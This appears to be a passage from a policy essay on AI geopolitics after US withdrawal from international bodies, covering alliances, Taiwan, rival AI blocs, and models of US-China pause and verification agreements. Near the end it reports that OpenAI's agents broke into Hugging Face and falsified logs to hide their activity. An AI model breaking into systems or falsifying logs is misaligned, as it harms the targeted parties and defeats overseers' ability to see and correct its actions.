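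Trump had already ordered a much wider withdrawal on 7 January 2026. His memorandum, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026), names 66 bodies, 31 of them part of the UN. Many deal with climate or development, but a few deal with security, including a European centre for countering hybrid threats, a forum that helps countries improve their cyber defences, and the UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which governments report their weapons imports and exports.

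The list leaves out NATO, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the OECD and the UN agency that sets telecommunications standards. The United States rejected global AI governance, but it still signed the Delhi summit's declaration, along with China, the EU and the rest of the G7, as Brookings points out. The declaration has no legal force, so it was easy to sign, but the United States had refused to sign even a non-binding declaration in Paris.

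### What has it kept?

Washington still wants other countries to use American AI. In Delhi, Kratsios promoted a programme that exports American chips, data centres and models, with loans from several government agencies and technical volunteers from the Peace Corps. He promised buyers that they would own and control what American companies built for them. They would still depend on the United States for the next generation of chips.

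The United States also launched Pax Silica in 2025, a non-binding agreement to secure supplies of AI models, chips and critical minerals that about two dozen countries have joined. America's CAISI and Britain's AISI still test Chinese models together.

The alliance treaties remain in force, but the US government wants allies to do more for their own defence. At a summit in The Hague in June 2025, NATO's leaders reaffirmed their promise of collective defence and set a target of spending 5% of GDP on defence and security by 2035. In its National Security Strategy of December 2025, the US government asked Europe to take primary responsibility for its own defence. In the National Defense Strategy, published a month later, it said it expected South Korea to take the lead in deterring North Korea. This is closer to the policy Nixon described to reporters on Guam than to the full withdrawal that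 Brooks and colleagues warn against.

A treaty is also of little use if allies don't trust it. In January 2026 Trump threatened several NATO members with tariffs to pressure Denmark into giving up Greenland. He dropped the threat within days, but allies could reasonably wonder how he would treat them in a crisis.

### Would allies build their own AI or nuclear weapons?

An ally that doubts American protection can arm itself or look for another protector. If several allies built their own frontier AI, the race would have more competitors, which usually makes it more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Allies might also trust each other's systems less than they now trust American ones.

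US allies are a long way from being able to build frontier AI on their own. The UN panel cites estimates that countries other than the United States and China have only 10% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. South Korea is paying for home-grown models, but in October 2025 it arranged to get more than 260,000 chips from Nvidia, an American company, to build its AI industry. Europe lacks chips, infrastructure and models of its own, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*.

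The Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026) warns that alliances could fracture unless Washington finds a better strategy for working with partners, and recommends a set of AI technologies that allies would share. Its commission included people from Nvidia, Google and Anthropic, companies that would sell much of that technology. A fracture is plausible, but the allies that have joined Pax Silica, such as Japan and South Korea, have so far moved closer to American AI.

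Nuclear weapons may be a more realistic choice for a rich country, since the technology is eighty years old. South Korea tried to build them once, when American commitments in Asia shrank in the 1970s. In a 2025 poll by the Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, about three-quarters of South Koreans wanted their country to have nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right that a nuclear arsenal protects even a small state from a rival with AGI, an ally without American protection has another reason to want one.

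The most dangerous time for a country building nuclear weapons would be before they were ready, when a neighbour might attack to stop the programme. Public support for such weapons does not reliably predict whether a government will build them. If South Korea did so, it would risk sanctions and have to leave the treaty that bars it from building a bomb. Europe also has an alternative that East Asia lacks. In July 2025 Britain and France agreed to coordinate their nuclear forces, which might reassure other Europeans without creating a new nuclear state.

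### Would China test the American commitment to Taiwan?

Under the deterrence model, a rival that sees a promise weaken will test it. Taiwan is the most likely place for this because the US promise there is already vague. The United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan in 1980 and has since sold the island weapons without saying whether it would fight to defend it, so a president can strengthen or weaken the commitment with a few words.

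At a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi told Trump to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua is a Chinese state agency, and the White House had not yet published its own account. Even if Xinhua reported Trump's reply correctly, it did not change American policy. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026) explains that "does not support" is the usual American formula, while "opposes" would have been a concession to Beijing.

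The earlier record is mixed. In December 2025 the National Security Strategy made deterring a war over Taiwan a priority, and the United States approved about $11 billion in arms sales to the island. The National Defense Strategy the following month did not mention Taiwan by name. China had held live-fire exercises around the island in late December. Under the deterrence model, the exercises could be a test of American resolve, but they came soon after a show of American support, so they fit the spiral model at least as well.

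Taiwan's chip factories link any war there to the AI race. They give the United States a reason to defend the island, and they gave China a reason to leave it in peace, because Chinese companies bought advanced chips from the same factories. American export controls have weakened China's reason. If a war stopped production now, American AI companies would lose more than Chinese ones, which already have fewer and worse chips. A Chinese government that feared an American AGI might see a blockade of Taiwan as a way to slow the whole American AI industry without attacking American soil.

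Such a plan would have serious weaknesses. The chips already in American data centres would keep working, so a blockade would take time to have an effect. China would lose a great deal of trade, including the ordinary Taiwanese chips that its own factories use. Seizing the chip plants would gain it little, since they can't run for long without foreign machines, materials and software. China claimed Taiwan long before anyone made advanced chips there, so AI could more easily change the timing of an attack than give China its reason for one.

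The United States is also trying to rely less on Taiwan's chips. Under a trade agreement of January 2026, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States, much of it in chipmaking. Once the new plants open, a president may care less about defending Taiwan. However, the National Security Strategy rates Taiwan's location, between Northeast and Southeast Asia, as more important than its chips, and new factories in Arizona will not make that location less important.

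### Would rival sets of rules make conflict more likely?

In July 2026 China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia among the first 29 members. By August it had 38 members, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). No G7 or EU member has joined.

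Washington then prepared to make countries choose. Reuters saw an unsent draft of a State Department letter to 35 governments that had expressed support for American AI policy. In it, the department warns them that they cannot belong to both Pax Silica and "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter does not name China, but an American official said "you can't have it both ways", according to The Straits Times' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*. Kazakhstan, which has minerals that chipmakers need, was the only country known to belong to both groups at the time.

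A split into two blocs could lead to escalation if each bloc treated a country's decision to join the other as a loss to its own security. The blocs might then compete over minerals and data centres in Central Asia or the Gulf. Countries that traded less with each other would also have less to lose from a war, and different technical standards could make it harder for one bloc to judge whether the other's AI was safe.

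So far the blocs are loose. WAICO deals only with civilian AI and lets its members join other groups, Sytnik (2026) explains in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Singapore belongs to Pax Silica and is considering a Chinese invitation. BRICS, a group of large developing countries, includes China and Russia, but four of its eleven members, including India, have stayed out of WAICO. Before the Shenzhen meeting, China's ambassador invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. China risked little by making the offer, since the United States was unlikely to accept.

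Most members of WAICO are also far from the frontier, so separate rules for them would hardly affect the race to AGI. American withdrawal is only one source of this danger, because the United States is still trying to lead when it tells other countries which group to join.

### Who would bring governments together in a crisis?

If AI agents of unknown origin were damaging banks and power grids in several countries, each government would need to know who was running the agents, whether the damage was deliberate and how to stop it. If the governments had no trusted way to compare what they knew, one of them might mistake a rival's accident for an attack.

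Chatham House, a British think tank, finds that no existing institution seems well suited to managing a global AI crisis. The UN is slow and lacks technical staff. The United States sees no reason to restrain its companies through an international agreement, and China will not let outsiders inspect confidential models. Chatham House thinks lasting rules may come only after a disaster, when governments can see that doing nothing would harm them more than acting.

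The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 gives some support to this view. The Soviet Union kept silent until Sweden detected the radiation. Five months later, governments meeting at the IAEA adopted one treaty on reporting nuclear accidents and another on helping the victims. They could act quickly because the agency already existed and both superpowers accepted its experts. AI has no similar agency, and no instrument can trace a dangerous model to its source.

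The United States need not call the meeting itself. The American and Chinese governments, the two most likely to be involved, could talk directly, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Other countries would still have to find out what was happening, and a quarrel between the two governments could close the channel just when they needed it.

### Could a smaller American role be safer?

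If China fears American dominance, it might find a less ambitious United States easier to get along with. Relations between the two countries improved while the United States was leaving international bodies. Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen was their third of 2026, and they had extended a trade truce until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Xinhua reports that they also agreed to plan for a relationship of "strategic stability".

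The withdrawals probably did not cause this. Beijing's main complaints are about Taiwan and chip controls, and the two leaders met during a new dispute over chips. Leaving institutions may even make the United States more frightening to other states if it keeps racing for AI dominance. The political scientist John Ikenberry argued in *After Victory* (2001) that a leading state reassures weaker ones by accepting rules that bind it too.

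Fewer commitments could also keep a local war from becoming a war between great powers. The invented figures below illustrate how this might work for Taiwan.

| American commitment | Chance that China attacks in a given year | Chance that the United States then fights | Chance of a war between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 2% | 90% | 1.8% |
| Doubtful | 6% | 50% | 3.0% |
| Clearly withdrawn | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |

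In this example, an attack on Taiwan is five times as likely after a clear withdrawal as under a firm commitment, but a war between the United States and China is less than a third as likely. Withdrawal would make that war more likely only if the chance of an attack rose above 36%. People who agreed on every number could still disagree about withdrawal, because those who care most about avoiding nuclear war could favour it and those who also count a war over Taiwan itself could oppose it. A doubtful commitment is the most likely to cause a great-power war, which fits Monteiro's warning about half-finished withdrawals.

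### Who has moved into the gap?

A smaller American role might also let other countries lead, as Canada did on landmines. China has moved fastest. Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), and China has offered 30 countries an extreme-weather warning system.

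Each WAICO member has one vote, and if members fail to reach a consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide. Sytnik doubts that equal votes will produce equal influence. The organisation has no independent scientific body, no compulsory way to settle disputes and no limit on the share of its funding that one donor may provide. China was the first to ratify the agreement. When Sytnik wrote, many other founders had still not ratified it, and WAICO had produced promises but few rules.

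The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* argues that Waico can shape how countries use AI even without formal authority. That seems right, because officials who train on Chinese systems may later buy them. Kratsios is trying to win over many of the same countries, and the US and China both promise them sovereignty over their own AI.

The UN's scientific panel on AI published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that science could not rule out catastrophic harm from more capable AI. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) also quotes the panel's warning that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, compares today's AI policy to regulating road safety without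 crash tests or speed limits, and hopes the panel will help countries agree on what to measure.

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Governments' top priority was building countries' ability to use AI, while most other groups put safety first. If that priority reflects what governments want, a UN agreement may do more to spread AI than to restrain it.

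The EU has the strongest rules. Its AI Act binds any company that sells covered systems in Europe, including American ones, and most large AI companies have accepted a voluntary code on how to comply. But Chatham House finds that few other countries are copying the law, and that pressure from industry and fear of an American backlash have moved the EU away from safety and towards competitiveness. The EU also has little say over what an American company trains and uses at home.

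Middle powers have achieved less. In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged them to act together instead of competing for the favour of larger states. Many people hoped the Delhi summit would give middle powers a path of their own, but Fortune described the summit as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". Chatham House says that countries anxious about losing access to frontier AI have become less willing to regulate it strictly.

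Some U.S. allies have leverage over frontier AI. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, South Korea makes memory chips, and Japan supplies essential materials. Together they could slow every frontier developer. They are unlikely to use that power against the United States while they depend on it for protection, but they would have less reason to hold back if they stopped trusting that protection.

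## Can rivals restrain the race without a leader?

Some US allies could slow frontier AI by withholding supplies, but no outsider can make the United States or China keep a promise about it. An agreement between them would hold only if each government could notice cheating in time to respond and expected to do worse by cheating than by keeping its word.

Rivals have restrained an arms race without a leader before. In 1989, American officials considering how to verify cuts in Soviet missiles asked whether they could collect the right information, whether a violation would matter, and whether they could respond in time (Gan, 2026, *Agreements Have a Clock*). All three questions are harder to answer for AI.

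### The dead zone

In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look alike, so a state can hide one behind the other. AI is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so an inspector who looked closely enough to tell the two apart would learn far more than the agreement required.

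An inspector at a nuclear power station learns almost nothing about the country's tanks or aircraft, but an inspector verifying a limit on military AI might have to see a model's code, its training data and the plans for using it. That could expose commercial secrets and military weaknesses, so Vaynman and Volpe reject the idea of an "IAEA for AI". They expect governments to keep competing even when both sides would gain from restraint.

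They think policy can make military AI easier to recognise, as it once did for rockets. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos to protect them, and launched the space rockets from open pads. Outsiders could then tell the two apart, although the superpowers hadn't moved the missiles to help inspectors.

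Vaynman and Volpe want a "cartel" of leading states and companies to deliberately create differences between military and civilian AI. Its members could require military AI to carry a cryptographic mark, run on separate hardware, or explain its decisions in ways civilian AI need not. Auditors would check for these features. Companies might join to avoid losing business, as American chemical firms did when exclusion from markets under the Chemical Weapons Convention threatened to cost them $600 million a year.

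Vaynman and Volpe argue that a cartel can last only if no member can keep an advantage secret for long, cheating gains a member little, and the first state to reach AGI can't use it to eliminate its rivals. The main objection is that a government would reject at least the last condition if it believed that reaching AGI first would win the race for good. A cartel therefore has little to offer the officials most likely to race recklessly.

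The rule would also be hard to enforce, because a mark identifies only the weapons of states that obey it. A state that wanted secret military AI could leave the mark off and run the system in a commercial data centre, where finding it would require the intrusive searches that the cartel was meant to avoid. Members could cut off a member that cheated from their technology, but this would hardly hurt the United States or China, since neither would sell the other military AI anyway.

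### Could the leader pay its rival not to race?

A different kind of bargain would let the leader continue and reward the laggard for stopping. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models this arrangement. The bargain is based on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and get help with civilian nuclear power in return. The model does not include an inspection body, despite the paper's title.

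In the model, two states accumulate discoveries in basic AI, and any new discovery by the more advanced state may produce transformative AI and end the race. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both states. Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, both race from then on.

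Sharing knowledge with a laggard would work better than paying it not to race. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough that its threat to race remains credible. If it accepted yearly payments instead, it would fall further behind until it could no longer threaten to race, and the leader would then stop paying. If it got all the money at once, it could race anyway.

When basic AI is valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep racing, and the stakes of winning are high, the bargain may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one example, both states cooperate when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If it is only one ahead, the laggard prefers to race. If it is three or more ahead, the leader thinks its risk of losing is too small to justify sharing anything.

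The basic model assumes that each state can see what the other is doing, but Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can hold even when monitoring is imperfect. The leader mainly needs to detect a large secret programme by the laggard, which would probably show up in hiring and purchases. The laggard has less to fear from the leader's secret progress, because it has already agreed to let the leader win.

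That last concession makes such a bargain between Washington and Beijing hard to imagine. China would have to accept that the United States would reach transformative AI first, and then trust it with the result. The United States also has less to offer than the model assumes, because Chinese companies already learn a great deal from American AI systems without promising anything in return.

### Can the leader tie its own hands?

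Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could make its victory less frightening. They propose that it commit in advance not to "trample" any other country, which they define as using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten that country's survival. They see the commitment as a way to protect Americans from a preventive attack, not as a favour to China.

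A promise of this kind faces two problems. The first is that a shift in power could weaken the leader's incentive to keep it. A president could stake the country's reputation on a public promise, but a government that expected to dominate the world might gladly accept the damage to its reputation. American voters might not punish their leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might no longer be strong enough to do so.

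Second, intentions change, even under the same president. A leader who sincerely wants restraint today might think differently once dominance is within reach.

Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make trampling very difficult or impossible. Another idea of theirs is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern an AI model's behavior. China would then have to verify that the model followed those rules and that the Pentagon had no second model without them, which leads back to the dead zone. If the United States broke its commitment after gaining overwhelming power, other countries might be unable to punish it.

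Partial reassurance could still be useful, because a rival will probably also doubt that the leader will gain a decisive advantage. Suppose China thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can provide such an advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would then get it, and a 40% chance that the United States would use it to trample China. The overall risk to China is then 10%. If American restraint halved the last figure, the risk would fall to 5%, which might be too small to justify a war. If China were certain that AI could provide a decisive advantage and that the United States would get it, the same restraint would leave a 20% risk.

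Private ownership of AI won't provide this reassurance by itself. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest cite.

### A pause that gets harder to keep

The United States and China could both stop if neither trusts the other to win. In the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", which Gan uses as a test case, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies train models only in places that inspectors can check.

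Counting chips avoids part of the dead zone, because an inspector can do it without reading any code. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an open research analysis showing that outsiders can detect data centres with computing power equivalent to about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Frontier companies train on far more than that. But the paper doesn't cover how the United States and China would check each other, or what they would do about a violation. Companies would also keep using chips to serve customers during a pause, so inspectors would still have to make sure that nobody was using them to train a better model.

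In Gan's model, such a pause could become harder to keep. He assumes the follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less to copy as it got closer. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their computing power every six months, so a follower that starts cheating later can catch up faster, even though the visible gap has not changed.

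In his main example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't find out in time. If the cheating is caught in time, both race, so when the chance of being caught is q, cheating yields 3.2 − 2.2q on average. Pausing is better once q exceeds about 32%. Detection can therefore deter cheating without being nearly certain, although at 32% about two out of three attempts to cheat would succeed.

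As the follower needs less time to catch up, inspectors have to work faster to have the same chance of detecting a violation, and faster inspection costs more. Each country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so it will not pay more than that for monitoring.

| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of monitoring to each country | Does the agreement hold? |
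|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, far short of Plan A's five years. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to 31.8 months, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme after discovering a violation, the agreement would be worthwhile for only 10.9 months. If the follower committed to matching the leader's safety research, that would rise to 25.5 months, because a safer pause is worth more to both. Limits on new chips should also help, because growth in computing power shortens the follower's catch-up time.

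A smaller lead makes the pause harder to sustain. A follower six months behind, with the same computing power as the leader, could catch up in 4.4 months through its own research. No agreement would then be possible at the main example's monitoring cost. If the countries had equally good AI, a country that cheated would pull ahead at once, so an agreement would be possible only if a short secret lead did not decide the contest.

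The threat to restart the race must also be believable. Fear of catastrophe is a reason to make an agreement, but too much fear can make the agreement unenforceable. The main example puts the chance of catastrophe in a race at 40%. In the scenario that Gan uses for the technology itself, the chance is 80%, and at first the leader would rather stay paused than respond to cheating by racing, so no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes less dangerous and the threat becomes credible, but the agreement holds only until month 10.4.

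Gan chose the values of winning, losing and monitoring for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. He also treats being overtaken during the pause as a serious defeat, although in his main example the leader would still finish first after restarting. More importantly for Vaynman and Volpe's argument, he counts only the resources that monitoring uses. If inspectors also exposed military secrets, monitoring would harm each country more and the agreement would end sooner, if it began at all.

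Even a successful pause might only postpone the danger. A two-year mutual pause reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7% if the first country to finish can then protect everyone, but the chance is 79% if the other country carries on to the finish by itself.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

None of these arrangements exists. The two governments have agreed only to talk. On 25 September 2026, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. China published its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are almost identical. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promises the next exchange "by November 2026", while China calls them the "AI Dialogue" and promises it "in November 2026".

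Neither text defines an incident, and it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be to qualify, and find technical staff to run the channel. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the channel to deal with serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

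On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a slightly larger agenda. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in charge of them. He also warned that they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences.

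Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made by AI and not to let AI take major military actions by itself, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This would go further than a November 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In Xinhua's vaguer account, Xi called for AI to remain under human control. In either version, outsiders can't see whether a person made a decision or merely approved a machine's suggestion.

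The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. He had resisted such limits for most of the year. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the countries would negotiate them or how they would work.

The governments could count the leaders' conversation as the exchange due in November, but it is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue. By contrast, China's commerce ministry said the Board of Trade, which the two countries set up after an earlier summit, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times.

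### What could a hotline prevent?

Some commentators have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone", a hotline that opened in August 1963 and ran between a pair of teleprinters. During the Cuban missile crisis the previous October, the American government took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. A direct written link was faster, and it left less room for mistakes than a conversation through interpreters.

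The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, the United States sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet leaders might have concluded that the United States was joining the war.

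An AI channel could prevent the same kind of mistake. If American agents broke into a Chinese power company by accident, a quick warning might stop Beijing from treating the break-in as the start of a war and help it shut the agents out. But Soviet forces could watch what American aircraft did next, while a Chinese official would have little way to check an American explanation, since a real attacker would also say it was an accident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who finds it unclear how either government could assure the other that it was not under deliberate attack.

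The government sending the message might not know the truth either. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to reports that VOA cites. A useful channel would therefore have to carry technical evidence as well as assurances, and some of that evidence could reveal secrets about the model.

The superpowers did not agree on what they had to report until 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accident or unauthorised act that might set off a nuclear weapon, and of unidentified objects on their missile-warning systems if these created a risk of nuclear war. The AI channel has no such list yet. It also depends on both governments being willing to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister refused a call from his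 American counterpart.

Communication channels cannot correct a fear that doesn't come from a misunderstanding, such as a declining state's fear of permanently losing its position. The hotline also did not slow the arms race. The Soviet Union had about 100 intercontinental missiles when the hotline opened and about 1,500 by 1972, when the first SALT agreements limited them.
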